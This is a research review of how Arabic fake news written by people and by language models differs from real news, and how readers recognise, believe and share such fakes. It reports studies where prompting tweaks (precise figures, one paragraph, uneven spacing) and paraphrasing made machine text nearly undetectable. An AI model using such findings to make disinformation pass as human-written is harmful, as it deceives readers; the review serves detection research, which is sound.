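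In one pair, the real article reports that pilgrims will wear electronic bracelets after a deadly stampede. The fake replaces the bracelets with devices attached to mobile phones, raises the death toll from 2,297 to 3,654, and ends with the hope that the devices will solve the problem.

Himdi, Weir and colleagues then counted words in 31 categories, using a program that labels parts of speech and their own Arabic word lists.

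| Words per 1,000 | Human fakes | Real news |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Assurance ("certainly") | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Hedges ("maybe") | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Cause or purpose ("because") | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Anger | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Joy | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 63.7 | 46.0 |
| Nouns | 414.0 | 441.6 |
| Adjectives | 107.0 | 111.2 |
| Verbs | 94.9 | 93.0 |

Words of contradiction were about six times as common in the fakes. The fakes had more words of assurance but also more hedges, so they weren't simply more confident. Emotional words were about equally common overall, at roughly 25 per 1,000 words, but the fakes had fewer words of joy and more of every other emotion. Positive and negative words were both slightly more common in the fakes.

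Some of these differences are tiny. Himdi, Weir and colleagues write that the fakes used verbs much more often, but the gap is only about 2%. They also give averages without showing how much individual articles vary, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The researchers connect the larger gaps to psychological research on lying. For example, a writer who worries about being believed may add assurances, and someone who imagines an event has fewer concrete details to name than someone who saw it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the two groups of writers differed in experience. Professional journalists wrote the real excerpts, while students, university staff and freelancers wrote the fakes, and amateurs may use more conjunctions even when they tell the truth. Having a third group rewrite the excerpts without changing the facts would have shown how much of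 the difference came from lying.

Research on Jayson Blair, an American reporter who lost his job at *The New York Times* in 2003 for inventing news, compares true and false articles by the same person, which avoids confusing the effects of lying with differences between writers. According to Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, Blair mostly used the present tense when he lied and the past tense when he didn't, and his false articles contained more emphatic words such as "truly" and "really". This evidence comes from one man writing in English, but an Arabic study could use the same method.

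Even a large difference in averages is of little use for judging a single short text. Words of contradiction appeared about once in every 200 words of the fakes, so many short fakes will contain none. Himdi, Weir and colleagues therefore combined the counts in a random forest, a classifier that uses the majority prediction of many decision trees. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Features used | F1 score |
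|---|---|
| Positive and negative words | 54.6% |
| Parts of speech | 58.7% |
| Emotions | 58.9% |
| Linguistic features, such as hedges and negations | 68.4% |
| Linguistic features and parts of speech | 78.6% |
| All except emotions | 79.0% |

Emotional words alone did little better than guessing, and the best combination of features did not include them. On this evidence, a reader who looks for angry language will miss many Arabic fakes, at least when the fakes imitate ordinary news.

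Himdi's doctoral thesis, *Classification of Arabic Real and Fake News Based on Arabic Textual Analysis* (2022), describes the differences between such fakes and real news as "only minor". Its classifier reached 77.2% accuracy and caught 17 of 26 fake articles about COVID-19, a topic outside its training data. The same kinds of counts also helped identify which country an article came from, so a classifier trained on real news from one country and fakes from another may learn the national difference instead.

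Satire is much easier to separate from real news. In *Fake or Real?*, Saadany and Mohamed (2020) reached up to 98.6% accuracy with 3,185 articles from two Arabic satirical websites and 3,710 from the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera. Each site has its own conventions, which probably helped, so high scores on satire don't show that software can recognise fake news meant to deceive.

### Four models and three ways of writing Arabic

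For machine writing, the fullest Arabic study is Al-Shaibani and Ahmed (2025), in *The Arabic AI Fingerprint*. They collected 3,000 abstracts from a database of Algerian academic journals, all published between 2010 and 2022 to avoid machine-written ones. ALLaM, Jais, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4 each produced new versions in three ways:

- from the paper's title alone
- from the title and about 400 words of the paper
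- by polishing the human abstract

For informal writing, Al-Shaibani and Ahmed used 3,000 book reviews from Goodreads and 500 hotel reviews from Booking.com. Most were in Modern Standard Arabic, but less formal than the abstracts. Here the models only polished what people had written, with instructions to keep any dialect and diacritics and stay close to the original length.

All four models shortened the reviews on average. Human reviews averaged 867 words, compared with 627 for ALLaM's versions, 449 for GPT-4's, 305 for Jais's and 225 for Llama's. Llama cut about three-quarters of the text, which is closer to summarising than to polishing. Human abstracts averaged 120 words, compared with 62 for those Jais wrote from only a title and 165 for those GPT-4 polished.

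Some models also changed the wording much more than others. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts the short word sequences two texts share and penalises texts that are too short. ALLaM's polished reviews scored 45.1 against the originals, while those of the other models scored between 4.2 and 11.3, so ALLaM seems to have edited much more lightly than the others.

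### Word-frequency curves

Al-Shaibani and Ahmed compared vocabulary with word-frequency curves. To draw one, researchers count how often each word occurs in a collection and rank the words, with the commonest at rank 1. They then plot frequency against rank on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. For most human writing the points fall near a straight line, a pattern known as Zipf's law:

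*f*(*r*) = *C* / *r*ˢ

Here *f*(*r*) is the number of times the word at rank *r* occurs, *C* is the count for the most common word, and *s* determines how fast the counts fall as rank increases. Taking logarithms gives log *f*(*r*) = log *C* − *s* log *r*, so *s* is the steepness of the line when log *f*(*r*) is plotted against log *r*. If *s* is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one.

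Suppose that a model uses its favourite word twice as often as people do, but that its curve is steeper:

| Rank | Human (*C* = 2,000, *s* = 1) | Model (*C* = 4,000, *s* = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 |

The model overuses the most common words and underuses less common ones. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed found roughly this pattern in the abstracts, after removing very common grammatical words. All four models used their five most common words more than people did. Most then fell below the human curve between ranks 5 and 20, and all dropped off much faster between ranks 50 and 100. The curves stop at rank 100, where words are still fairly common, so they don't cover rare words.

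The way a model produced the abstract made a large difference. The most common word in the human abstracts was الدراسة ("the study"), which appeared 1,972 times. The table shows how often each model used its most common word, usually "the study" or "the research".

| Model | From the title | From title and content | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 6,533 | 5,397 | 3,270 |
| GPT-4 | 6,039 | 4,313 | 3,852 |
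| Jais | 2,703 | 2,896 | 1,723 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7,594 | 6,918 | 3,059 |

These are raw counts, and most of the machine abstracts were shorter than the human ones. When ALLaM had only a title, it used "the study" about five times as often per word as people did. Jais's polished abstracts contain the phrase less often than human ones by raw count, but they averaged only 69 words, so it made up a larger share of their text.

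Part of this repetition probably comes from a lack of information. "Algeria" was the fourth most common word in the human abstracts. It was missing from all four models' top ten words when they worked only from titles, but appeared in all four lists when they could draw on the paper. Working from titles, ALLaM also used المتوقع ("expected") 2,143 times, presumably because the titles didn't include the results and it had to predict them. But the share of the most common words also rose when models polished complete human abstracts, so missing information doesn't explain all of the repetition.

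The same could happen with fake news, so repetition might be more useful for detecting fakes that a model writes from a headline than fakes it only rewords.

In the reviews, the machine curves were closer to the human one. They mostly lay below it because the machine reviews were shorter. Halving the amount of text lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Llama's curve was also steeper, while ALLaM's stayed closest to the human curve.

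In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) report a similar split between writing and editing, though their study didn't focus specifically on Arabic. Across eight models and five kinds of text, a few features consistently distinguished generated text from human text, chiefly how predictable the words were and how varied the vocabulary was. AI-edited text didn't show the same pattern and was much harder to tell from human writing.

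### What detector scores reveal about style

Al-Shaibani and Ahmed also trained XLM-RoBERTa to distinguish human texts from one model's, then tested it on texts from all four models. If a detector trained on one model's texts works on another's, their texts presumably share some stylistic features.

The detectors scored between 99.55% and 99.96% F1 on abstracts from the model they were trained on, and most also worked well on abstracts from the other models. The weakest result was 86.39%, from a detector trained on GPT-4 and tested on Jais, which missed 23% of the Jais abstracts. That score overstates how well the detector worked, because there were three machine-written abstracts for every human one, and a program that labelled everything machine-written would also have scored about 86%.

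The reviews gave a very different picture. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on ALLaM | Tested on Jais | Tested on Llama | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 90.7 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 96.8 |
| Jais | 85.9 | 96.8 | 65.6 | 93.6 |
| Llama | 43.2 | 39.1 | 98.7 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 93.2 | 57.2 | 97.5 |

A detector trained on reviews written by Llama scored 29.25% on reviews written by GPT-4. It seldom mislabeled human reviews as machine-written, but it detected only 18% of the GPT-4 reviews. When trained on Llama's abstracts and tested on GPT-4's, the detector scored 99.83%.

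Nearly all the failures involve Llama. Reviews by ALLaM, Jais and GPT-4 were apparently similar enough for a detector trained on one model to work fairly well on the others. Llama's reviews were different, perhaps partly because they were so short. XLM-RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens, so it probably received just the beginning of a typical human review but the whole of many Llama reviews. A detector could then have learned to classify texts shorter than this limit as machine-written. But length can't explain everything, because the detector trained on Llama identified more of ALLaM's reviews than of GPT-4's, although ALLaM's were longer.

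In another test, a single classifier sorted texts by whether a person or one of the four models had written them. Its F1 scores ranged from 94% to 98% on abstracts. On reviews, it scored 95% for Llama but only 67% for ALLaM, whose versions had kept the most of the original wording and so gave the classifier fewer differences to detect.

The experiment can't show whether machine-written text is easier to detect in formal Arabic than in informal Arabic, because the genre and the method of generation changed together. Models wrote some of the abstracts from a title, while every machine review was an edited human text. Comparing the reviews with only the polished abstracts would be fairer.

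Results may also differ for news. The classifier that Aljaloud and colleagues tested on Arabic government news scored well below most of these results on abstracts, though both the classifier and the models were different.

### Emotion and personality

In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) controlled for length by asking six models for texts about as long as the human ones. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Medium, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Jais. They wrote English tweets that expressed an emotion, and short texts in formal standard Arabic that expressed a personality trait, such as extraversion. Alsadhan told them not to name the emotion or trait.

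Classifiers could tell the machine texts from the human ones with an F1 score of 0.97 in English and 0.95 in Arabic. Removing all punctuation lowered the scores to 0.92 in English and 0.93 in Arabic, so the Arabic machine and human texts evidently differ in more than punctuation.

When Alsadhan put the English texts through QuillBot, a paraphrasing program, the share of machine texts that the classifier caught fell from 95% to 34%. The classifier seems to have relied on surface features that paraphrasing can change. Alsadhan didn't repeat the test in Arabic, because the dataset was small and no reliable Arabic paraphrasing tool was available, so we don't know whether Arabic texts would lose their machine features as easily.

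Alsadhan also tested whether people and models express emotion in the same way. A classifier trained to recognize emotions in English tweets written by people scored 0.77 on other human tweets but 0.18 on machine ones. A classifier trained on machine tweets scored 0.77 on machine tweets and 0.21 on human ones. One reason may be that the models were not allowed to name the emotion, whereas people who write an angry tweet can say that they are angry.

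The Arabic results were less clear. A personality classifier trained and tested on human texts scored only 0.45, so it had barely learned the task. When trained and tested on machine texts, it scored 0.83, which suggests that the machine texts expressed each trait more uniformly than the human texts did. However, there were only 1,335 human texts, and a larger collection might have narrowed the gap.

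### An older result about adjectives

*Ensemble learning approach for distinguishing human and computer-generated Arabic reviews* (Alhayan and Himdi, 2024) found that adjectives made up 6.3% of the words in computer-generated product reviews and 0.46% in human ones. Human reviews repeated fewer words, scoring 0.645 on a measure of vocabulary variety, compared with 0.212 for computer-generated reviews. They also contained more hedges (2.5% compared with 0.05%).

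The machine-written reviews behind these results came from GPT-2 and ULMFiT, which predate ChatGPT and wrote much less fluently than current models. The human-written reviews were English Amazon reviews that other researchers had put through Google Translate, so they aren't good examples of how Arabic speakers write.

The adjective figure is also hard to believe. At 0.46%, the human reviews would contain about one adjective in every 217 words, although people reviewing a product usually describe it. In the Hajj news, about 11% of words were adjectives. The table of results has other oddities, such as singular pronouns making up 4.7% of the words in computer-written reviews when all pronouns together make up only 4.3%. The software may have mislabelled many words, so this study is not enough reason to treat adjectives as a sign of machine-written Arabic.

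### Emotion and rhetoric in disinformation

Studies that directly compare human and machine disinformation have looked at other languages. In English news, *MegaFake* reports that machine-written fakes had longer sentences and required a higher reading level, while human-written fakes used far more emotional words. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) also found stronger negative emotions in ordinary news written by people, but it describes an earlier comparison of COVID-19 misinformation in which the machine-written texts were more emotional.

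The instructions given to the models may explain much of this disagreement. A model told to write a news article will probably imitate a newspaper's neutral tone, while one told to alarm people will use alarming words. Genre also matters. Alsadhan's machine-written English tweets were easier to read than the human ones, whereas *MegaFake* reports the opposite for news.

NxtGenFake, a Norwegian-led project on machine-written disinformation, studies persuasion techniques. In *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025) started with 19 English propaganda articles published before ChatGPT, which were largely true but left out important facts or took them out of context. They had five models (ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, the French Le Chat and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates) rewrite each one, asking for a similar article with a "more persuasive,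 compelling and stronger tone".

On average, all five models used more persuasion techniques than the original writers. The biggest increase was in loaded language, such as "chilling development". The models also appealed more to authority and to fear. Grok and DeepSeek changed the most, and Le Chat and Falcon the least.

The models used more loaded language, as expected, because the researchers had asked for a stronger tone. More interestingly, they used a narrower range of techniques, tending to repeat popular ones and drop less common ones, such as calling opponents "snowflakes". These results are preliminary because only one person labelled the texts.

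Jære reports that the machine texts in the same project also often cited vague authorities that readers can't check, in phrases such as "experts believe". They tended to end with an appeal to values, such as arguing that something must be done to increase fairness or public trust. People can write this way too, and an operator can ask a model to name a source or leave out the closing appeal.

Instructing a model to write more subtly may also make its style less distinctive. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compares human and machine persuasion in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. Openly persuasive machine texts could be easier to detect than human ones, but detectors did consistently worse on subtly persuasive machine texts.

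NxtGenFake's published comparison covers only English. Its predecessor, Fakespeak, studied human-written fake news in English, Russian and Norwegian. It found that the fakes overused expressions of certainty, such as "obviously", more so in Russian than in English. The Hajj fakes also had extra words of assurance, so Arabic fake news may share this tendency. But Alvestad and colleagues concluded that fake news has no universal language, because its features change with the culture, the context and the writer's motive. For instance, people who lied for ideological reasons used more metaphors than Blair, who lied for money.

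### Which differences apply to Arabic fake news

| Difference | What researchers compared | Language and genre |
|---|---|---|
| More words of contradiction and assurance, fewer nouns | Human fakes and real news | Arabic news about the Hajj |
| Heavier use of the commonest words | Human and machine texts | Arabic abstracts |
| Shorter texts after polishing | Human and machine texts | Arabic book and hotel reviews |
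| Longer sentences, fewer emotional words | Human and machine fakes | English news |
| More loaded language, fewer kinds of persuasion | Human and machine propaganda | English articles |

Only the first row concerns Arabic fake news, and it doesn't cover machine-written text. The Okaz study by Himdi, Zamzami and colleagues has the texts needed for a direct comparison, but its abstract gives classifier scores and no measurements of style.

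Heavy repetition seems the most likely of the differences in the other rows to appear in Arabic fake news, because all four models showed it and the test was in Arabic. However, abstracts, unlike news stories, have a fixed purpose that invites phrases like "this study aims". Khairallah and Zubiaga's collection includes human and machine-written Arabic news, so researchers could draw the same curves for news without gathering new texts.

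The claims about emotion are much less safe to apply to Arabic. They conflict even within English, and in the Hajj fakes emotional words did not reliably indicate whether a story was true. The rhetorical habits are easier to test, since an Arabic speaker could count phrases like "experts believe" in a few hundred machine-written fakes and a few hundred written by people. Until someone does, a vague source in an Arabic story is a good reason to check the claim but weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

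## Whether readers recognise, believe and share the fakes

Differences in style affect readers only if they notice them, and someone who notices that a machine wrote a story may still believe it. Experiments with readers measure several things that people loosely call "being fooled". Arabic speakers have taken part in a few of these experiments, mostly on recognising machine-written text. No published experiment appears to measure how far machine-written and human-written fakes persuade people reading in Arabic.

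### Four outcomes

Suppose someone reads the invented story about a library that charges visitors for every page. Researchers could ask four different questions about it.

| Outcome | Question to the reader | What a good test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising machine authorship | Did a person or a program write this? | Human and machine texts of the same kind |
| Recognising falsehood | Is this story real or fake? | True stories as well as fakes |
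| Believing the claim | Does the library charge a fee? | A comparison group that hasn't read the story |
| Willingness to share | Would you post this? | Ideally, a record of what people really post |

Knowing that a machine wrote a story doesn't tell readers whether it is true or protect them from being persuaded by it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 US residents policy messages with different authorship labels. Labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them.

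Recognising a fake is different from disbelieving it. People asked to sort real stories from fakes are on the alert, but in ordinary life they may not consider whether a story is true.

Belief alone doesn't determine whether people share a story. They may post one they doubt because it is funny or embarrasses a politician they dislike, or believe one without caring enough to pass it on.

### Whether Arabic speakers recognise machine writing

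Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested how well people recognise machine-written text in nine languages, including Arabic. To find out how well people can do at best, they used 19 annotators who were native speakers and researched or worked with language models. In most of the tests, an annotator saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one, so guessing would score 50%. The news articles were ordinary journalism and machine versions of it, not fakes.

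One annotator compared 1,000 articles from the Egyptian newspaper *Youm7* with articles by GPT-4o and told them apart 92.7% of the time. On 100 pairs from another collection of Arabic news, accuracy was 100%.

The main clue in the *Youm7* articles was layout. GPT-4o divided its articles into short sections, while the human articles appeared as one continuous block. Wang, Xing and colleagues suggest that these blocks may come from how the human texts were collected and converted. If so, the annotator was partly recognising a side effect of data processing. In the other collection, there were also clues in the writing. Journalists gave more dates, sums of money and phone numbers and told events in order, while GPT-4o wrote something closer to an essay, with stock references to "Saudi Vision 2030", the kingdom's economic reform plan.

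The annotators then wrote better instructions for the models. For the second news collection, they asked for precise figures, a clear sequence of events, uneven spacing and a single paragraph. Recognition fell from 100% to 66%. On *Youm7* articles it fell from 92.7% to 52.0%, which is close to guessing. Some clues remained, such as the phone number 123456789, but even experts would probably recognise careful fakes less often than the first scores suggest.

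An annotator judged 900 tweets in dialect, one at a time. People had written a third of them, and GPT-4o and Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had written the rest. The annotator labelled 50.1% correctly, whereas answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. The share of tweets that the annotator took to be human, calculated from the published results, shows how the mistakes arose.

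| Dialect | Tweets by people | Tweets by GPT-4o | Tweets by Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 52.0% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| Moroccan | 54.0% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| Levantine | 69.3% | 85.3% | 41.3% |
| Gulf | 81.3% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

In Levantine Arabic, GPT-4o's tweets seemed human more often than people's tweets did. In Gulf Arabic, the annotator recognised most of the human tweets, but mainly by labelling nearly every tweet as human.

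These figures come from one annotator, who is unlikely to speak all four dialects natively, and each cell covers about 75 tweets. A Moroccan might do much better on Moroccan tweets. Still, short dialect posts give readers few clues. The annotator relied mostly on formulaic emojis, odd topics, unnatural tone and, for Qwen2, foreign words and mixed dialects.

### Recognition and preference in nine languages

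The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the annotators improved the instructions. Ranges combine several models or test formats.

| Language | Kind of text | First instructions | Improved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | News, *Youm7* | 92.7% | 52.0% |
| Arabic | News, second collection | 100% | 66.0% |
| Arabic | Summaries | 82.0% | 63.0% |
| Arabic | Dialect tweets | 50.1% | Not given |
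| Chinese | Answers to questions | 98.0–100% | 94.3% |
| Chinese | Student essays | 97.0–98.0% | Not given |
| Chinese | Government reports | 97.2% | Not given |
| English | Summaries of peer reviews | 99.8% | Not given |
| Hindi | News | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Italian | News | 88.0–100% | 81.0–85.0% |
| Japanese | News | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Kazakh | Wikipedia | 79.7% | Not given |
| Russian | News | 100% | 86.5% |
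| Russian | Academic summaries | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Vietnamese | News summaries | 80.3% | 63.2% |
| Vietnamese | Wikipedia | 50.7% | 47.3% |

The languages can't be ranked from this table because the kinds of text differ between them. Machine-written Vietnamese looks hard to recognise in Wikipedia text, which models have trained on heavily, but much easier in news. The table's figure for the first Japanese test is also doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives 62% instead.

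Annotators at first recognised machine-written news fairly easily in every language, but after the models were given better instructions, accuracy fell by at least 17 percentage points in Hindi, Vietnamese and Arabic. Average accuracy over all the retested material fell from 87.6% to 72.5%.

Ordinary readers would probably do worse. Wang, Xing and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew language models well recognised GPT-3.5's writing more than 90% of the time on average, while people without that experience scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese.

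Ten annotators also said which texts they preferred, but only in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. They could choose the human text, a machine text from the first instructions, a machine text from the improved instructions, or none. Overall, they chose the human text about half the time, but for Arabic tweets, Arabic summaries and Russian summaries they chose a machine text at least two-thirds of the time.

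Wang, Xing and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to favour machine text when people can't identify the source. However, two of the three texts were machine-written, so a random choice would also be a machine text two-thirds of the time. The Arabic result therefore shows that its two annotators had no strong preference for human writing. Only scores well above two-thirds would show that they preferred machine text.

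Annotators of Chinese texts tended to prefer the human answers and essays, which they could nearly always recognise. The exception was questions about emotional problems, where three of four annotators preferred the machine's replies, partly because some human replies were unkind. These preferences do not measure whether the annotators believed the texts.

### Telling true stories from fakes

Readers in the Okaz study recognised roughly half of the Arabic fakes, and no other Arabic result gives a comparable rate. Experiments in English give more detailed evidence on how well readers recognise falsehood.

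*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* reports on a 2024 competition at Penn State University. In its first phase, 110 students and staff used language models to create 252 fake stories, with prizes for the most convincing. For nearly half of the stories, the creator gave the model a false statement to expand. Some creators asked for invented quotations, mixed in true facts or told the model to "make it more believable".

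Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, half of them real, without using the internet. They caught about 60% of the fakes and did no better on the real stories, many of which they called fake. GPT-4o also caught about 60% of the fakes but was much better at recognising real news, probably because it had learned about those events in training.

The readers were suspicious partly because they knew there were fakes to find and because the organisers had picked unusual real stories. But a warning doesn't have to make people distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that, among 749 US adults, short briefings on how misinformation is written improved judgement without that side effect.

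People found it especially hard to spot stories that creators had revised by hand, catching 38% of them, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. These percentages match 5 and 10 out of 13 stories, so they are only weak evidence that human editing helps a machine-written fake to pass as real. People did better than GPT-4o on invented local news, catching 67% compared with 29%. Knowing a place evidently helps, and models are trained on little text about small communities.

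The competition shows that people struggle with fakes that humans and models write together. Because it included no fakes written by people alone, it can't show whether the models made the task harder.

Local knowledge was less useful in another experiment. For *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela showed 56 South Africans and 33 people from elsewhere ten true South African news articles and ten fake versions written by GPT-4o. All the articles were in English. Readers rated each one from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true").

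The paper reports that South Africans were better at judging true news and worse at judging fakes. It measures how far ratings fell from the ideal answer, and converting those distances back into average ratings shows a simpler pattern.

| Readers | True articles | GPT-4o's fakes |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups rated the fakes slightly higher than the true articles. South Africans' ratings of true news were closer to the ideal mainly because they trusted all the articles more, which also put their ratings of fakes further from it. The study had 89 mostly young participants and ten stories of each kind, so the small differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that either group could tell true from false.

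GPT-4o kept much of each true article and changed or added details about a key figure, such as a personal grudge behind a police chief's accusations. Readers who recognise the names and background will find most of such a story familiar, and the same could easily be true of a reworked Arabic newspaper article.

### Believing and sharing

The clearest comparison of belief and sharing is *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2024). The researchers showed 988 US adults twenty fake news items about COVID-19 in random order, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. The participants didn't know that every item was false or that a model had written half of them. They rated how accurate each item was and said whether they would share it on social media.

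| Response | Human-written fakes | GPT-4 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judged somewhat or very accurate | 49.6% | 36.3% |
| Would share | 11.59% | 11.94% |

People believed the human-written fakes more often than GPT-4's, by 13 percentage points, but were about equally willing to share both. The correlation between belief and sharing was only 0.162, so belief accounted for less than 3% of the variance in sharing. Measuring only belief would have made GPT-4's fakes seem less dangerous than the human ones.

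The belief result doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote less convincingly. Fact-checkers or earlier researchers had selected the human fakes, and many of those claims had presumably spread because people found them plausible or striking. GPT-4 received one plain request to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19, without being told to make it convincing or given the same false claim to reword.

The items were also single sentences, such as "COVID-19 vaccine causes infertility in women and men", so they don't test whether a model can write a persuasive article. With only ten items of each kind, a few unusually believable human claims could explain much of the gap. The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result applies to the early period of machine-written fakes.

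Bashardoust and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found the opposite, with people believing false tweets by the older GPT-3 more often than false tweets by humans. They suggest that the difference between tweets and news may explain the conflict, but differences between the false claims could explain it just as well.

Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, came closer to comparing human and machine versions of the same claim. In June 2023, 1,601 people in Spain and the UK each read three short articles about three false stories: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the Cambridge Dictionary's new definition of "woman" had changed British official records, and that COVID-19 vaccines had created a new blood type. People and ChatGPT had each written versions that supported the story, opposed it or stayed neutral. None carried the name of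 a news outlet.

According to the abstract, authorship had no significant effect on trust. But in the analysis of clickbait and insulting language, readers rated ChatGPT's articles 0.35 points higher for trust than human ones, a statistically significant difference. The scale's top score was 7 or 8 (the paper gives both). The difference was similar in size to the effects of clickbait headlines, which lowered trust by 0.46 points, and expert quotations, which raised it by 0.26.

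ChatGPT's largest advantage, about 1.3 points, was in articles that correctly denied the false story that the vaccine changes people's blood type. For articles that supported one of the three falsehoods, the same analysis implies an advantage of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's fakes were slightly more believable, and better evidence that it wrote a more convincing correction.

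### Do machine-written fakes persuade more?

Persuasion experiments usually measure a change in opinion, often by comparing people who read a message with people who didn't. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) summarises an early example in which 43.5% of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group. Such a result shows that machine-written propaganda works, but researchers need a third group that reads human-written propaganda to test whether the machine-written kind works better.

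Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined studies that made this comparison. They found seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ − *M*ₕᵤₘₐₙ) / *s*

Here the two *M* values are the average outcomes for people who saw the model's messages and people who saw the human's, *s* is how widely individual outcomes vary around those averages, and *J* is a small correction for limited sample sizes. The combined *g* was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

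An average near zero can hide real differences in both directions. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results was not due to chance. Together, the model, the topic and whether people read a message or held a conversation seemed to explain most of that variation. But with only 12 results to test so many factors, it is too early to say where models have an advantage.

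Only one of the 12 results concerned propaganda, and it used GPT-3. The others concerned conversations or short messages, mostly about health and politics, that were not fake news. One of the seven studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found models about as persuasive as ordinary people writing about policies such as a carbon tax. Readers who found the model's messages persuasive tended to credit the author with facts, logic and a calm tone, all of which a fake can imitate.

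Later experiments confirm that AI-generated messages can change minds, but they don't show that these messages do so better than ones written by people. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of AI-generated political message, and all four shifted attitudes. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), which appears to describe the same work, reports a shift of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Personalised messages and conversations did no better than one generic message. If that also holds for fakes, models may help deceivers mainly by producing text cheaply rather than by tailoring it to each reader.

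In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before talking to a model, just afterwards, and again after the researchers had explained the experiment. In one of the studies, they also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish it. A test of Arabic fakes would also need to measure what people believe separately from what they would post, although a model can respond to a person's doubts during a long conversation, which a news article can't do.

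The closest experiment to an Arabic one on persuasion is in Hebrew, a related language. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then read paragraphs written by a person or a GPT-4 program, or discussed the questions with one or the other on Telegram, and answered again.

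| Contact | Answers changed, human partner | Answers changed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading paragraphs | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Conversation | 23.6% | 19.2% |

The differences between people and GPT-4 were not significant. With 250 answers in each cell, the gap for paragraphs was seven answers. No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the changes may just be people wavering. The human texts were only three or four sentences of personal opinion, and participants knew whether a person or a program was addressing them. The experiment suggests that GPT-4 could argue in Hebrew about as effectively as an ordinary person, but it didn't involve news or lies.

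Two Arabic studies compare how people judge AI-written and human-written text, but neither tests whether readers believe a false story. In *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*, Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025) had 186 people in the United Arab Emirates rate the clarity and quality of 15 road-safety messages by GPT-4 and 15 by human experts. *The Attitudes of Journalists Toward Written Content Generated by AI* (2024), in a journal on Arab media, asked journalists to judge anonymous articles by four journalists and three AI platforms.

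Little evidence supports the general claim that machine-written fakes persuade people more than human-written ones. Most comparisons find little difference between the two, and in the Lausanne and Munich experiment people believed the human fakes more. But nearly all of this evidence comes from English texts and models that have since been surpassed, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for a current model carefully instructed to deceive.

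### Would the results hold for an Arabic news audience?

People who take paid surveys are not a typical news audience. Of the 3,610 people Bashardoust and colleagues first recruited, only 1,185 passed the attention tests and finished. Removing careless participants makes the answers more reliable, but it may also remove the readers who matter, such as people who skim a family WhatsApp group. Participants also only said what they would share, which has no real consequences, such as embarrassment.

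The source of a story may matter more than its wording. Song and colleagues left out the names of news outlets because readers react to them, but in real life people usually get a story from a relative or a familiar news page. If they trust that source, slightly smoother wording may hardly matter.

Repetition could also make readers more likely to believe a fake. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (2025) describes repetition as a shortcut that makes a claim seem credible without careful thought, although the result it discusses there comes from tests on language models. An experiment that shows each fake once can't measure this effect. It would also miss a possible advantage of machine writing, which lets one person word the same lie in fifty ways so that fifty people seem to have reported it.

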